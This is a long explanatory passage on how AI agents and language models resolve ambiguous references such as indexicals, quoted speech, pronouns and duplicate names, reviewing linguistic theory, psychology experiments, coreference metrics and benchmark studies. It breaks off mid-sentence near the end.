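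To pass on the same request, the assistant has to reword it, for instance as "send document 881 to Dana Ruiz". Lee, Zu and colleagues worked on this problem at Amazon in *Converting the Point of View of Messages Spoken to Virtual Assistants* (2020). If a user said "tell Bob I love him", most voice assistants of the time would send Bob the message "I love him". Lee and colleagues' rules changed "he" to "you" when it meant the recipient, and "I" to "he" or "she" when the assistant was reporting what the sender said. In preparing their data, they assumed that an ambiguous "he" or "she" always meant the recipient, so "ask Bob if he's coming for dinner" becomes a question about Bob even when the user was talking about Bob's son.

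The assistant could instead keep Dana's words and mark them as hers: *Dana wrote, "Send it to me."* Kaplan held that quotation is the only way in English to make an indexical depend on a context other than the actual speaker's. He called any other device that did this a "monster" and denied that English had any. Stevens (2020) defends this claim, arguing that the proposed counterexamples work much like quotation. If that is right, an agent that strips quotation marks from a message removes the main sign of who "I" refers to and which day "tomorrow" is counted from.

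Suppose that on Tuesday morning Dana asks her agent to deal with this: *Sam wrote on Monday, "Book me a room for tomorrow."* Sam needs the room for himself on Tuesday. An agent that read the quoted words as if Dana had just written them would book a room for Dana on Wednesday.

*Un-considering Contextual Information* (Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz, 2025) tested four models from 2024 on 1,600 multiple-choice questions about indexicals, with and without quotation marks. The models averaged 99% accuracy on "I" outside quotation marks. Inside them, three models stayed at about 89% or higher, but DeepSeek-V3 fell to 17% when the surrounding story hinted at the wrong person. The models did much worse on "tomorrow". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro always chose the day after the outer speaker spoke, GPT-4o did so 94% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 83%. As a result, they looked accurate on unquoted sentences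 but scored very low on quoted ones. Current models may do better, but a test with only unquoted sentences would miss this fault.

Scheduled instructions resemble a problem case for Kaplan's theory, the answering machine message "I am not here now". The message would be false if "now" meant the time of recording. Kaplan took "now" to mean the time of playback, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Indexicals* lists several later papers on such recordings. If a user saves the instruction "every morning at eight, tell me what's on today", then "today" has to mean the day of each run, while "me" still means the user who saved it.

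Agents that work together can also disagree about what time words refer to. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) examines a pipeline in which one model drafts an answer and another grades it, and the two interpret "previous" from different points in time. Both interpretations are reasonable English, so the revising model has to work out whose standpoint the task's rules require.

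In a group chat, the agent must track several people who each call themselves "I". The model interfaces tested in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) had no separate roles for different users, so the researchers put all messages in one user role and labelled each with its author. With speech, the label can be wrong. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of earlier research, describes assistants that mistook a nearby speaker for the main user and let that person alter a request.

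*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai et al., 2026) tested memory systems on first-person questions whose answers depended on who was asking. A dedicated memory system and an ordinary search over the raw messages tied for the best score, 47%. These results overstate everyday error rates because the benchmark includes only questions that a baseline system had answered incorrectly. Across the whole benchmark, the systems failed to find the relevant message more often than they misread one they had found.

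### Two people called "mom"

An agent's memory can commit it to a reading before anyone gives an instruction. Suppose a user mentions that Priya "is covering the Northwind account", and the agent stores "Priya covers the Northwind account", losing the hint that the arrangement is temporary. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, measured this loss with pairs such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". In 210 of 381 pairs, the model writing the note changed the first form to the second and kept the second as it was. The reverse never occurred. The wording affected some models that later read the notes. GLM-5.2 acted without asking the user on 64% of "works" notes and 40% of "is working" notes, though one other model showed the opposite pattern and several showed no difference.

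Adding a newer note about Tom may not correct this. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports that an outdated memory can influence an agent's answer even when the agent recognises the newer one.

*Time and Space* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that personal agents store uncertainty about who a word refers to instead of resolving it at once. In its example, a user's files use "mom" for both the user's mother and mother-in-law. A family chat calls someone "mom", and a bank transfer to a person under her legal name has the memo "mom living expenses". If the agent links "mom" to the wrong woman when it first reads the chat, the link looks the same in the stored data as a correct one. Cheng and colleagues would have the agent keep both women as candidates, with the evidence for each, until new evidence separates them. The transfer alone wouldn't be enough to tell them apart, since people also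 send money to mothers-in-law.

When a question depends on "mom", the agent works out an answer for each candidate. If the answers agree, it gives that answer without finding out which woman the user meant. Otherwise, it asks the user, naming the candidates and the evidence that distinguishes them. Three ambiguous words with four candidates each would require 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 answers, and Cheng and colleagues limit the procedure to two ambiguous words. The procedure also saves fewer questions when the user wants an action. "Send mom the photos" has a different recipient for each candidate, so the agent would have to ask whenever both women were candidates.

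Other designs resolve references earlier. The prompt in *Remembering Through Change* (2026) makes a model either link each person or thing it comes across to one stored entry, create a new entry or discard it. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) has the model merge "my roommate" and "Emily" when a user says "my roommate Emily got married". That link is safe for this sentence, but next year the user may have a different roommate. *EvoMemState* (2026) is closer to Cheng and colleagues' proposal because it can leave two conflicting records unresolved until more evidence arrives.

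Cheng and colleagues argue for their design but have not tested whether it works. They built and timed only the search layer, on a store of 341 documents. A keyword lookup took a median of 0.07 milliseconds and a search by meaning 0.85 seconds, but these timings don't show whether the agent picks the right "mom". They have not built the part that would hold the candidate sets. They describe an evaluation comparing their design with one that forces a choice when storing a record, but they have not run it or done a user study. They acknowledge that an agent that asks too often will seem pedantic, and that they don't know how often it should ask.

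Even the worked example, which uses invented records, has a gap. A hospital slip lists a patient and names the user as the person accompanying her. The walkthrough treats this as proof that the patient is the user's mother, but she could be the user's mother-in-law. A wedding photograph in the example has the mother-in-law's name on the back, and comparing it with the patient's name might have ruled out the mother-in-law, but the walkthrough doesn't cite the photograph as evidence.

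Studies of what memory systems discard offer some indirect support. In Panthi and colleagues' exploratory test, a model given free-text notes acted the same whether the user had said "works" or "is working", but it acted differently when the records kept the user's own words. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, a simple keyword search over the original messages scored higher on average than four of the five memory systems. Both results favour keeping the original words, which Cheng and colleagues' design also does, but neither study compared storing a set of candidates with storing a single link.

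## How people refer and what they do when it fails

People learn to refer to things in conversation, where the listener can interrupt or ask "which one?" They bring the same habits to agents. A user who types "email Alex" may be relying on help that human listeners give without thinking but the agent doesn't.

Psychologists once left the listener out of their account of referring. *Changing ideas about reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) describes an older theory, Olson's, in which the speaker looks over the possible objects and, alone and in one step, picks a description just sufficient to separate the right one from the rest. If "the circle" and "the small figure" each fit more than one object, the speaker has to say "the small circle". The theory suits written instructions, but people refer to things differently in conversation.

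### Settling on a name together

*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) reports an experiment in which eight pairs of students sat with a screen between them. Both students in a pair had the same twelve cards, each showing a black figure made from the pieces of a tangram, a Chinese puzzle. The figures look vaguely like people or animals, and nobody has a ready name for them. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to tell the other, the matcher, how to put the same cards in that order. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time.

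On the first trial, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating", except with two arms sticking out in front. By the fourth trial, the description was "the ice skater". Across all the pairs, directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth, and their speaking turns fell from 3.7 per figure to about one. Only 2% of placements were wrong. *Coordinating beliefs in conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) reports that many other studies have found the same pattern, and describes one pair that went from 54 words for a figure to 4.

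Olson's theory predicts some of this shortening, but not all of it. As a pair works through the cards, fewer remain to cause confusion, so each figure should need fewer words than the one before. On the first trial, descriptions shortened at a rate of 4.6 words per card. If directors were saying only enough to exclude the remaining cards, the rate should have been the same on the sixth trial, but it had dropped to 0.4. By then the pair had a name for each figure and used it regardless of how many cards were left. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite an earlier finding by Krauss and Weinheimer that speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back.

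The names came from a routine that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call presentation and acceptance. The director offers a description, and the matcher accepts it or shows that it isn't enough. When one director said "the rabbit", the matcher answered only "uh", and the director added that it was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down. The matcher can accept by saying "okay" or by letting the conversation go on, which also signals that she thinks she has understood, though she may be wrong.

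An agent that starts work on "the launch document" without comment therefore signals, as a person would, that it knows which document the user means, so the user has no reason to add anything. The short names are also risky because people outside the pair that made them may not understand them. "The ice skater" would have been little use to a student who joined on the sixth trial. An agent whose harness doesn't retrieve last week's conversation is in the same position, but the user may keep using last week's names.

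### Objects the speaker cannot see

Both students in the tangram task knew that they had the same twelve cards. An agent and its user, however, often have different things in front of them. For example, the agent may search a drive holding files that the user has never opened.

*Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* (Hawkins and Goodman, 2016) describes a 2003 experiment in which Keysar, Lin and Barr tested a similar mismatch. A participant moved objects around a four-by-four grid on instructions from a director, who was working with the researchers. Covers on some cells hid their contents from the director but not from the participant. In one case, both people could see a cassette tape, but only the participant could see a roll of sticky tape. The director asked the participant to move "the tape". Since the director couldn't know about the roll, she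 had to mean the cassette.

When the instruction also fit a hidden object, participants tried to move that object 30% of the time. Each participant faced four such cases, and 71% tried to move the hidden object at least once. Nobody did so in the control condition, where the hidden object didn't match the instruction (a battery, for example).

Keysar and his colleagues concluded that people first understand words from their own point of view and correct for the speaker's only with effort. One objection is that the hidden object was often the better match for the words, as a roll of tape arguably is for "the tape". Hawkins and Goodman attribute the errors to the scripted instructions, because a director who knows that some cells are hidden from her would normally say more than "the tape" in case one of them contains another tape. A listener who expects this extra detail will take "the tape"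 to mean whichever object it fits best.

In *The division of labor in communication*, Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018) tested this explanation online with 116 pairs. Listeners went for the hidden object 51% of the time when directors had to send the original wording, and 20% of the time when directors chose their own words. Across both groups, errors fell from 43% on the first critical instruction to 30% on the fourth as listeners gained practice. In a separate experiment with coloured shapes, speakers who could see only one star were more likely to mention its colour or texture if some cells were hidden from them.

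The extra words didn't always help. One of the grids contained a round hairbrush and a flat one that the director couldn't see. "Hairbrush" is more precise than "brush" but fits both. The directors couldn't know which detail mattered. A user who has forgotten that the company employs two people called Alex has the same problem, and might write "Alex from work" to be safe, though that describes both.

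Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *The director task*, objects to the whole design. Outside the laboratory, people can refer to things they can't currently see, and the grid task requires participants to forget this. In her own version, 21 pairs played on two computers, and the experimenter told them that one object in each display was hidden from the director. On some trials this was untrue, and the director, who could see both a blue fish and an orange one, asked for "the orange fish". The word "orange" would have been unnecessary if the director could see only one fish. The followers always clicked on the right object, but 16 of the 21 said afterwards that they had suspected the director could see the other one.

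People often ask for files in closed folders, so an agent has reason to consider more than what is on the user's screen. It should consider the files the user knows exist, and it may have evidence about which those are. The user could easily mean a document they edited last week, but probably not one that a colleague saved thirty seconds ago.

### Working back from the choice of words

The followers who grew suspicious were asking themselves why the director had chosen those words. In 2012, Frank and Goodman turned this kind of reasoning into a formula, the Rational Speech Act model. The listener's probability for a referent is proportional to its prior probability (how likely it was before anyone spoke) times the chance that a speaker who meant it would have chosen those words. For an object *o* and an utterance *u*, in the version that Hawkins and colleagues give:

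P_listener(*o* | *u*) ∝ P(*o*) × P_speaker(*u* | *o*)

To work out the speaker's choice, the model imagines a literal listener, who knows only which words are true of which objects:

P_literal(*o* | *u*) ∝ P(*o*) if *u* is true of *o*, and 0 otherwise

P_speaker(*u* | *o*) ∝ exp(α log P_literal(*o* | *u*) − cost(*u*))

The cost is the effort of producing the words, and α sets how strongly the speaker prefers more useful words. When α is 1 and the cost is zero, the speaker chooses each word with probability proportional to the chance that it would lead a literal listener to the right object.

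Suppose a folder holds three files: a launch plan in a text document, a launch plan in a spreadsheet, and a budget in a spreadsheet. The user says "open the plan", and the only other phrase they might have used is "the spreadsheet". Before the user speaks, all three files are equally likely to be the one they want.

1. A literal listener who hears "the plan" gives each of the two plans a probability of 1/2. On hearing "the spreadsheet", the same listener gives 1/2 to the spreadsheet plan and 1/2 to the budget.
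2. A speaker who means the text plan has to say "the plan". One who means the spreadsheet plan can use either phrase, and since both work equally well, says "the plan" half the time. One who means the budget never says it.
3. The listener multiplies these chances by the prior of 1/3, which gives 1/3, 1/6 and 0. Dividing each by their total, 1/2, gives 2/3 for the text plan, 1/3 for the spreadsheet plan and 0 for the budget.

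"The plan" is literally true of two files, but it favours the text plan, because a user who wanted the other might have said "the spreadsheet". A different prior can reverse this. If the user has been working on the spreadsheet plan all morning, the listener might start it at 0.6 and the other two files at 0.2 each:

| File | Chance the speaker says "the plan" | Result with equal priors | Prior after the morning's work | Result with that prior |
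|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text plan | 1 | 2/3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Spreadsheet plan | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Budget | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The formula ranks the candidates, but it doesn't tell the agent whether 0.6 is enough to act on.

The basic model has a known limit: it assumes both people have the same objects in mind. Suppose a colleague has just added the text plan and the user hasn't noticed. The user can't mean a file they don't know about, and only one of the two files they do know about, the spreadsheet plan, is a plan. A listener who took this into account would be certain that the user meant the spreadsheet plan. With equal priors, the basic model instead favours the text plan by two to one, which is much the same mistake as reaching for the hidden roll of tape.

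Hawkins and colleagues extend the model to speakers who allow for objects they can't see. Allowing for them is manageable when every object is a shape with one of a few colours and textures. With everyday objects, speakers could not plausibly list everything that might be behind a cover, and how they are still more informative is an open question.

### Huh? Who? She had a boy?

Listeners in conversation can ask what a speaker means instead of inferring it. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) examined how often they do, using 48.5 hours of informal talk between family and friends in twelve languages from eight language families, including Argentine Sign Language. It found 2,053 cases in which one person signalled a problem with what another had just said, about one every 1.4 minutes. These include mishearings and other problems,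 so the rate for unclear references alone must be lower.

In every language studied, people used three main forms to ask for clarification. "Huh?" leaves open what the problem is. "Who?" picks out the part that was unclear. With "She had a boy?", the listener offers an interpretation for the speaker to confirm. People tended to choose the most specific form they could. "Huh?" and its equivalents made up an estimated 39% of requests in good conditions but 78% when there was noise, presumably because someone who has missed most of a sentence can't be specific about it.

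The specific forms take more effort to produce but save the other person work. "Huh?" usually makes the speaker repeat the whole thing, while a proposed interpretation may need only a "yeah". On average, the question and the answer together were no longer than the utterance they repaired. For an agent with two Alexes to choose from, "Which Alex?" is a better reply than "Sorry?", and "Alex Chen?" is better still if the agent has good grounds for the guess.

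Misunderstandings are harder to repair in writing than in speech. Goddard and Gillespie (2025) studied 3,750 Reddit posts and all their comments in *Conversational repairs on Reddit*. In 58% of these discussions, somebody questioned or corrected what another person meant, but 45% of these attempts got no reply. Users have more reason to answer their own agent than a stranger on Reddit, but they may have left their desks by the time it asks. A question that would take two seconds in person can then delay a task until morning.

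Goddard and Gillespie also collect figures from earlier studies of how people correct what they have said. The speaker supplied the correction in 16–24% of utterances, and the other person in only 3–6%. So if a listener or an agent gives the speaker a chance to notice a slip, the speaker will often correct it.

### Building first and asking afterwards

In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied what people do when they are following instructions and a phrase could mean two things, something ordinary conversation doesn't show. They used conversations between people building with coloured blocks in a world like the video game *Minecraft*. One person, the architect, could see the target structure but couldn't place blocks. The other, the builder, could place and remove blocks but didn't know the target. These roles are roughly those of a user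 and an agent.

Experts had already marked what the referring expressions meant in 100 of these dialogues. They marked 149 of 7,600 mentions (about 2%) as ambiguous. Madge and colleagues combined these labels with another team's record of the questions people asked.

Builders readily asked questions. The dialogues contain 182 clarification questions and 218 requests for confirmation, and 77% of the dialogues have at least one clarification question. (Madge and colleagues report the questions and requests as 3.1% and 3.7% of utterances, but their own count of 3,343 utterances gives 5.4% and 6.5%.) Most of the questions were about missing details of the task. When an architect asked for two orange blocks without giving a direction, the builder replied "how should they be oriented", and another builder asked "what color blocks?"

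Builders almost never asked about ambiguous references. The comparison used 40 expressions with at least two possible referents, of which 24 referred to something in the conversation and 16 to something in the block world. One of the 24 was near the subject of a later clarification question, and builders asked about none of the 16.

Many of these ambiguities didn't matter. When an architect says "that's perfect", nobody needs to know whether "that" is the last block or the whole tower. Others led to mistakes. When one architect said to place a block on each side of "the previous one", the builder guessed wrong, and the architect replied, "not the one you just placed". The builder moved the blocks and asked, "like that?" In another dialogue, a builder misunderstood "the same thing on the other side" and had to redo a lot of work.

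Madge and colleagues then gave language models the same conversations up to the point where a question might be useful, and collected their replies. For "the previous one", a model asked for clarification and offered two readings of the phrase. When told to build a tower on "the red end", Llama 3.3 asked which end of the red blocks was meant and gave the coordinates of both. No model asked "like that?", as the builders had.

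The comparison rests on only 16 expressions about the block world, the only ones for which Madge and colleagues judged whether questions were relevant, and one person did the judging. Human builders scored 0 and the models scored between 0 and 5, so even the best model, Llama 3.3, did not ask a relevant question about most of the ambiguities. The prompt also required the models to include a question if anything was potentially unclear, an instruction the human builders did not receive in those words. The models are old and include Llama 2, from 2023, and small versions of Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

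Asking more questions isn't necessarily better. The models asked between 276 and 383 questions over the whole test, and some were poor. One model asked how the blocks already in place were oriented, although the harness had supplied their positions. Madge and colleagues suggest that reasoning step by step makes models ask more. Llama 2 did ask more when prompted to reason, but Llama 3.2, which they count as a reasoning model, asked 278 questions, compared with 276 for Llama 2 without that prompt. They did not measure whether any of the questions would have helped with the building task.

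### When the block cannot be moved back

The builders' habit of guessing and then checking makes sense for blocks because a misplaced block takes only a moment to remove and the architect is watching, so mistakes are noticed quickly. Placing the blocks first also makes the question easier to ask. The builder only had to say "like that?", while the model's question about "the previous one" took 26 words, including a set of coordinates, to describe the two possibilities. Of the three forms of repair, "like that?" is an offer to confirm, with the blocks themselves as the proposed interpretation.

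The method works less well when any of these conditions is missing. If the agent emails Alex Kumar a confidential launch plan meant for Alex Chen, asking the user "like that?" afterwards is too late, because Kumar may already have read it. Hospital staff check who a patient is before an operation for the same reason. The user also has to be able to see what the agent did, as the architect can see the blocks, and a closing message such as "I've emailed Alex" doesn't show which Alex got the email.

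Some actions can be undone only for a while, or only if somebody notices. If an agent moves the wrong folder to the trash, the user can restore it only if they notice it's missing before the system empties the trash. An architect in the block world would have spotted the mistake within a turn or two, but a user who set the agent to work overnight won't, and by morning the agent may have taken several other steps that depend on the wrong choice.

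The agent can sometimes recover the builders' advantage by writing the email with Kumar's full name and address filled in, then showing the user the draft before sending it. The user can still correct the recipient at that point, just as a misplaced block can still be moved. But they have to check every draft, which may be more trouble than answering "Alex Chen?", and checking only helps if they read the address line.

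## How language models link expressions within a text

A user writes to an agent: "Nobody has opened the old plan since March. It still has the wrong prices, so please delete it now that the new plan is ready and Alex has approved it." The first two uses of "it" refer to the old plan, and the third refers to the new one. An agent that links the second "it" to the new plan will look for the wrong file, and a better search will make it more likely to find and delete that file.

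Two expressions corefer when they refer to the same thing, as "the old plan" and the first "it" do. Coreference resolution sorts the mentions in a text (the individual occurrences of referring expressions) into one group for each thing. This links words only to other words, so to find out which file on the drive is "the old plan", the agent must also match the name to a record.

### Scoring the groups

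Excluding Alex and everything else mentioned only once, the message contains five mentions: "the old plan" (a), "It" (b), the "it" in "delete it" (c), "the new plan" (d) and the "it" in "approved it" (e). The correct groups are {a, b, c} and {d, e}. A system might instead return {a, b} and {c, d, e}, which would make the new plan the thing to delete.

B-cubed, a measure that Amit Bagga and Breck Baldwin proposed in 1998, scores each mention separately and averages the results. For a mention *m*, let S(*m*) be the group the system put it in and T(*m*) its true group:

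precision(*m*) = |S(*m*) ∩ T(*m*)| / |S(*m*)|

recall(*m*) = |S(*m*) ∩ T(*m*)| / |T(*m*)|

For each mention, precision is the share of the system's group that belongs with that mention, and recall is the share of the true group that the system grouped with it. A mention counts as a member of its own group.

| Mention | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| b | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| c | 1/3 | 1/3 |
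| d | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| e | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| Average | 11/15, about 73% | 11/15, about 73% |

MUC, an older measure, counts links instead. Connecting the expressions within each true group takes three links in total, two for the old plan and one for the new. The system found two of the three, so its recall is 67%. Its precision is also 67%.

B-cubed scores weight every mention equally, but an instruction often depends on one or two of them. In a very short message, one mistake can lower the score by a quarter or more. In a long email thread with 200 mentions in forty groups of five, moving one mention into the wrong group leaves B-cubed precision and recall both at about 99.2%. If that mention is the "it" in "delete it", the agent deletes the wrong document, and a developer comparing systems by their scores would hardly notice the difference.

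*How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?* (2026) studies pronouns that Chinese speakers omit and listeners infer. It judges the coreference metrics MUC and B-cubed poorly suited to evaluating them because these metrics score every mention. Instead, it checks whether the expression the model chose for each missing pronoun belongs to the right group of expressions with the same referent. A test for agents could similarly score only the mentions that determine what the agent acts on.

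### Which links go wrong

A single score also hides what kind of mistake a system makes. Kummerfeld and Klein (2013), in *Error-Driven Analysis of Challenges in Coreference Resolution*, wrote a program that turns a system's groups into the human annotators' groups step by step, then sorts the changes into seven types of error. They ran it on the entries to a 2011 competition and on several publicly available systems. The counts below are averages over ten of the best systems:

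| Error | What the system did | Average count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided entity | Split the mentions of one thing between groups | 2,082 | 25% |
| Conflated entities | Put mentions of different things in one group | 1,690 | 20% |
| Extra mention | Added a phrase that the annotators had not marked | 1,157 | 14% |
| Missing entity | Left out a whole group | 1,152 | 14% |
| Missing mention | Left one mention out of its group | 1,138 | 14% |
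| Extra entity | Made up a whole group | 1,107 | 13% |

The shares exclude the seventh type, span errors, which were much less common. In a span error, the system finds a mention but gets its boundaries wrong, such as marking only "Gorbachev" in "Soviet leader Gorbachev".

Misplacing the "it" in "delete it" causes two of these errors at once by dividing the old plan's group and conflating the two plans. Such overlaps were normal, and only 21% of the divided-entity errors involved a piece of text with no other error. The misplaced piece was a lone pronoun in 36% of the divided cases and 39% of the conflated ones.

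Divided entities were the most common error, and correcting all of them would have raised the combined B-cubed score by 4.5 points. Correcting every missing entity would have raised it by 7.0, though these errors were only a little over half as common. A team trying to improve its score would therefore have had good reason to fix missing entities first, but for an agent about to delete something, mistaking two plans for one is probably more dangerous.

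The systems also did badly when a pronoun came before the phrase it referred to, as in "Before you send it, check the report." They linked about 11 of 275 such pronouns correctly. These errors hardly affected their scores because fewer than 3% of the pronouns in the test were of this kind, but people naturally write such sentences when giving instructions.

The work above predates large language models. *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026* (2026) describes a system built on one for a multilingual coreference competition. Across 27 collections of text, the system marked an average of 18.3 mentions per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), 16% fewer than the 21.8 in the annotated training texts. The system can't link a mention it hasn't marked. In the three English collections, the rate ranged from 5% below the annotated rate to 5% above it, but it was 69% below in Ancient Hebrew and 98% below in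 Latin. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different portions of each collection, and it doesn't show whether the system linked the mentions correctly.

### Sentences with one right answer

In 1972 the computer scientist Terry Winograd gave an example of a pronoun that grammar alone can't resolve. City councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or, in another version, because "they" advocated violence. Changing the verb changes the referent of "they" from the councilmen to the demonstrators, and a reader needs to know something about councils and demonstrations to see why.

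In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern used such pairs to create a test called the Winograd Schema Challenge. A program that always chose the nearest noun, or always chose the subject, would get only one sentence in each pair right. Experts wrote the sentences by hand, so there were only a few hundred, and some could be solved through word associations. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues released WinoGrande, with about 44,000 problems that crowd workers wrote in pairs. They used an algorithm to filter out problems that a model could solve from such associations.

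The best model tested in the WinoGrande paper scored 79% on WinoGrande, compared with 94% for people, though the same kind of model reached 90% on the original Winograd schemas. OpenAI reported 87.5% on WinoGrande for GPT-4 in 2023. That was already close to the human score, and models have improved greatly since then, so the test has little left to measure.

High scores on these sentences don't guarantee that a model will do well on similar ones. *Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B on sentences in which the verb strongly favoured one person. The model was right 90% of the time when asked directly about the event, such as who wanted to ask something, but only 40% of the time when asked "Who is 'he' referring to?" in the style of a Winograd schema. In many cases, it treated the second question as being about a famous person or a literary character.

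For agents, the main limitation of both tests is that every problem has exactly one right answer. A model can therefore get full marks by always picking somebody, and it never gains anything by answering "I can't tell."

### When more than one thing fits

In "Anna told Susan to look out the window. She saw that the rain had stopped," "she" could be either woman. General knowledge doesn't settle the question, so a good reader would leave it open. An agent has two competing tasks, choosing a referent when the text favours one and holding back when it doesn't.

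Shore and colleagues tested both abilities on 1,930 sentences, about half of them clear and half ambiguous. Under a bare question about an ambiguous sentence, Llama 3.1 70B nearly always chose somebody, and GPT-4o usually did. Other prompts invited them to answer "ambiguous". Here are some of the results:

| | Right on clear sentences | Noticed ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 77% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, bare question | 88% | 23% |
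| GPT-4o, told it may answer "ambiguous" | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, asked whether the ambiguity "can be resolved" | 5% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, bare question | 90% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told to reason step by step about ambiguity | 43% | 75% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was no better at handling both clear and ambiguous sentences. It scored 42% on the clear ones and 73% on the ambiguous ones with one prompt, and 36% and 84% with another.

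The gap between people and models is probably smaller than the table suggests. People could answer "probably Anna", and Shore and colleagues counted this as correct on a clear sentence and as noticing the ambiguity on an ambiguous one. Someone who leaned the right way on the clear sentences and said "probably" every time would have scored 100% on both. Under most of these prompts, the models could only name a person or say "ambiguous". The clear sentences weren't perfectly clear either, since the verb only favoured one reading. Even so, GPT-4o's fall from 88% to 5% shows that changing the prompt can move a model from guessing too often to hardly answering.

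GPT-4o was also less accurate on unambiguous sentences about women than on those about men. With the strictest scoring and the same prompt people had received, it was right on 35% of the sentences about women and 52% of those about men, while people scored 49% and 53%. An agent with the same fault would confuse two colleagues called Ruth and Amanda more often than two called Matthew and Joshua.

Ellinger and Groh (2025), in *It Depends*, tested how models respond when they aren't told that a reference might be ambiguous. They built short conversations that introduced a few things and then asked about one of them as "it". In a resolvable case, the conversation might mention a helicopter and a drum before the user asks, "Why can it fly?", which fits only the helicopter. Adding an owl makes the case unresolvable, because owls fly too. The test had 52 resolvable and 227 unresolvable cases, using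 eight questions about properties such as flying, being sweet and being made of wood.

The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek v3, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B in English, French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. GPT-4.1-mini classified the replies and agreed with a human on 98% of a sample of 500 English replies. When the reference could not be resolved, a reply counted as correct if it asked which thing the user meant, hedged ("if you mean the owl..."), or answered for both possible referents.

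On the resolvable cases, every model was correct more than 90% of the time in every language. On the unresolvable ones, models answered directly in 78% of replies, without hedging or asking a question. Some of these replies explained both the owl and the helicopter, so the figure overstates how often models picked a single referent. Ellinger and Groh don't report the split, but their figures for Qwen3-32B allow an estimate. It hedged in 41% of its replies, asked a question in 8%, and was correct in 70%, so about 21% explained both referents without hedging or asking, and about 30% left one out. GPT-4o asked a question in only 5% of its replies. GPT-4o-mini was correct in less than 13%, so it must have left out a possible referent in the great majority of cases.

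When a user's question could refer to either of two things, answering for both is sensible. For example, an agent can explain how both owls and helicopters fly. This doesn't work for most actions. An agent that can't tell which of two launch plans the user wants deleted shouldn't delete both.

### "Respond in simple language"

Ellinger and Groh then repeated the test with an added sentence asking the model to respond in simple language. The share of straightforward answers to the unresolvable cases rose from 78% to 97%. GPT-4o hedged in under 2% of its replies, down from 35%, and almost stopped asking questions. The best model's rate of correct replies, averaged over the languages, was 70% without the request and 38% with it. The request made little difference on the resolvable cases.

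The user had asked for a change of style, and the model guessed without saying so. People who ask for simple language include children, language learners and people with cognitive impairments, who may be less likely to notice that it guessed. Developers often tell agents to be brief, which could have a similar effect, though Ellinger and Groh didn't test this.

Training can change this behaviour. After training on 1,388 pairs of better and worse replies, all about things that fly, Llama 3.1 8B replied correctly to 96% of unresolvable questions about the other properties, up from 13%. With the request for simple language, the rate rose from 14% to 92%. Without that request, the trained model asked a question in 60% of its replies and hedged in 36%. But this comparison used only unresolvable cases, in which a question always counts as correct, so a model that had learned to ask about everything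 would have done just as well. The trade-off that Shore and colleagues found makes that a real possibility.

The closest follow-up from 2026, *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie), tested ten models on general questions instead of pronouns. Of the 1,000 questions, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", since different actresses played her in the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also flagged many of the clear ones. When simply asked to answer, no model included a clarifying question in more than about 5% of its replies.

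Giving the models relevant passages from Wikipedia made their answers more accurate but made them even less likely to ask for clarification. This is worrying for agents, which usually have search results in context when they choose a target. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were well behind the best available when the study came out, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current agents. The gap between recognising an ambiguity and mentioning it is still worth testing for in any model.

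### Which attribute belongs to whom

When a contact search returns Alex Chen, launch team, 2051, and Alex Kumar, customer success, 3378, the model must keep track of which team and number belong to which person. Even if it understands the instruction, it can still attach 3378 to Chen. Researchers who study the inside of models call this linking of a thing with its attributes "binding". An agent's binding of a phrase to an identifier is different and is visible in the tool call, but the tool call depends on the internal binding.

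A language model computes a vector, or long list of numbers, for each token at each stage of processing. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) looks for internal bindings in these vectors. Its main task gives the model a text in which Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and the model has to identify the city each person lives in.

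They proposed that the model adds a kind of tag to each vector. If *f* is the part of the vector that represents the word itself and *b*(*k*) is the tag for pair number *k*, then:

vector for Alice = *f*(Alice) + *b*(0), vector for France = *f*(France) + *b*′(0)

vector for Bob = *f*(Bob) + *b*(1), vector for Thailand = *f*(Thailand) + *b*′(1)

Each person's tag is paired with a country's tag, though the two are different vectors. To answer a question about Bob, the model searches for the country whose tag is paired with his.

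If this is right, swapping the tags on the countries should make the model answer as if Alice lived in Bangkok, even though the text hasn't changed. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to one country's vector and subtracted it from the other's. They did the same for the people. The figures below show how often the model, a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters, gave the answer that fits the original text:

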